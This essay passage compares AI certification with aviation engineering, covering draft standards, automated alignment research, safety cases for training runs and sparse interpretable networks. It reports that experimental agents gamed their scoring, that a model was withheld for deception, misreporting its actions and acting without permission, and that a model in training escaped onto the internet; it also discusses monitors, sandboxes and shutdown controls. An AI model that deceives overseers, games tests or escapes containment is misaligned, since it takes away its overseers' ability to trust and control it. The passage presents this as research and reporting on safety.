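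Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write rules for AI. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the committee concluded that existing aviation standards aren't adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

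The committee then started drafting a new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's page for the committee lists the standard as a draft due by the end of 2026. Manufacturers have reasons to want the standard, and *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions two tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path.

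A network with fixed weights can give the same answer every time it receives the same picture, as long as the program that runs it makes no random choices. EUROCAE's description of AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, unlike other aircraft software, is therefore misleading for the runway camera. However, engineers have no way to work out from the requirement what the network's answer will be.

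### Whether a network is an engineered artifact at all

Some engineers think the difference is more than a lack of documentation. In *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, Mao and Hong (2025), of Huawei's research laboratory, argue that AI programs aren't engineered artifacts in the traditional sense. An engineer designs a traditional artifact according to chosen rules, to perform a given function, and checks it against a specification. People can then predict its behaviour from those rules.

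On this view, a product has quality if it does what its specification requires. Engineers can measure how far the actual output departs from the expected one, and can often bound the uncertainty by showing that the departures follow a known statistical pattern. Mao and Hong say this is impossible for an AI program, because nobody can specify the expected output for most of the inputs it will receive.

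The argument is strongest for general-purpose chatbots. If someone asks for advice about a marriage, no specification contains the expected answer, and the developers' published statements of intended behaviour are too general to supply one. The argument is much weaker for the runway camera, since people can look at a picture and say whether it contains a vehicle. Many other tasks have no single right output, but their outputs can still be tested. For example, there are many ways to write a program that sorts a list, and an engineer can check any of them by running it.

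The statistical part of the argument is also too strict. Engineers can estimate how often errors occur without knowing how their sizes vary, as in the earlier calculation about 3,000 requests. The obstacle for chatbots seems to be getting a representative sample of requests.

Mao and Hong's definition would also exclude some products that engineers designed, such as the early time-sharing computers whose performance nobody could predict. And Mao and Hong accept that a user may be able to set rules for a particular job and judge the program's answers by them. Anyone can check whether a model has compared 9.10 with 9.11 correctly, but checking a protein design takes a chemist. So how well engineering methods work depends more on how narrowly someone defines the job than on whether a network does it.

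### Repairing failures without an explanation

Engineers can repair a network without tracing its fault to a part, if they can measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the whole cycle of changing a model, testing it and changing it again. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to make small language models less prone to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

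For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also an AI model, checked that the method didn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

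The score came from three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Closing 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.1 on another gives an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

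For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than the original model in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The variety of tests mattered, because working towards a single test didn't produce improvements that carried over.

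Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck.

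The agents' methods only mitigated the problems. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents also didn't need to know why the models misbehaved. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained a model on those of its own answers that didn't give in to the user. Jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals, were a partial exception. There the agents drew on earlier research into the inside of networks, combining retraining with an edit to a pattern of activations that researchers had linked to refusing.

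A smaller experiment came closer to commercial practice. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The agent had to address all ten failures together, because reducing one can make another worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% for good behaviour in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

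The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan, and none of these attempts reached the top three.

These failures suited automation because public tests for them already existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves vaguer questions whose answers people can't easily judge. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices, even without trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such questions. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

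### A model that failed its acceptance test

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned as its next leading model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. Jain said it also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

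In engineering terms, the model failed its acceptance test. Deciding that it shouldn't go on sale didn't require finding the weights responsible for the deception. Jain's comparison with the previous model also resembles the record of improvements that Aravantinos and Diehl recommended, except that the new model was worse.

Comparing a model with an earlier one is a weaker standard than a fixed requirement, because the earlier one may not have been good enough either. OpenAI does have written acceptance rules, in its *Preparedness Framework*, which forbид deploying a model with "High" capabilities in certain dangerous areas until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI's leaders decide whether it has, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a committee of the board, whereas an airliner manufacturer has to convince an outside regulator.

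OpenAI hopes to make the repair by returning to the same base model and putting it through more reinforcement learning, according to the interview. That is closer to repeating a stage of manufacture than to replacing a faulty part in a car.

An acceptance test can catch only the failures somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model for long tasks had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways existing tests had missed. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Engineers respond to accidents in much the same way, turning each one into a requirement for the next design.

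### Arguing that training may continue

When tests can't cover everything, safety-critical industries often require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents earlier, before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

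Under the proposal, a developer would have to argue that training doesn't reward cheating, that the model can't escape from its test environment, and that monitors will catch it if it misbehaves. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures, such as keeping records that the model can't alter and checking whether it recognises that it is being tested. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the training run. If nobody responded to an urgent alert in time, training would stop automatically.

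The guidelines also restore a form of tracing. Developers sometimes use one model to write training data for another or to grade its answers. If the first model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to find everything it contributed to and undo the effects.

Most of these measures apply to the computers and people around the network. This is a sensible response to the break in the usual sequence, because engineers can divide and trace the requirements for a shutdown system even if they can't do so for a network's weights. In November, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* described a system at OpenAI that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is an ordinary requirement that engineers can test by timing how long the output takes to stop.

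Protection around a network can still fail. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited access to the internet, and the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses. If a sandbox (a sealed environment for running the model) failed in 1 of 1,000 escape attempts and the monitor missed 1 of 100, both would fail in 1 of 100,000, provided the failures were independent. But a model that can find a gap in the sandbox might also be good at evading the monitor, so a safety case can't just multiply the two rates.

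OpenAI has since extended the idea to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

### Networks built to be readable

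Engineers could avoid some of these difficulties if training produced internal parts that people could read. Feature extraction tries to make an ordinary network readable after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections.

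After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest networks. The researchers then gave the networks 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it well while every other part was frozen at its average activation.

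The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with 12 internal parts and nine connections, determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. Near the start of the network, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which selects the matching closing mark.

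Someone can therefore trace the requirement "close with the same mark" to nine particular weights. Disabling the parts of the circuits badly damaged the networks' performance on the tasks, so the networks were using those parts to perform them. But the four main components of this circuit have 41 connections in all, and tracing these nine doesn't show what the others are for.

Such a trace can help predict a network's mistakes, as a circuit for closing Python lists shows. Python lists are written in square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The network estimates how deeply a list is nested from the average number of opening brackets per token. If it treated any average above 0.15 as nested, it would correctly classify a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens, which averages 0.2. But the same two brackets in 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the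 network should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete network. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

The explanation exposed a fault before any test had, which is what engineers want from traceability. Still, nobody designed the circuit. The researchers decided how many weights could be nonzero, while training determined which ones and what they would do. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely.

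Sparse networks are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary networks of comparable ability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. For a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the team hasn't managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In circuits for more complicated tasks, the parts still do several jobs.

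Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse networks to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for quotation mark type and carried the change over to the ordinary network through these connections, the ordinary network became much more likely to end a double-quoted passage with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

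A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks. Counting the zero weights, which need no explanation, this covers a large share of each network. The same tests didn't give that result for ordinary networks, where a single weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.
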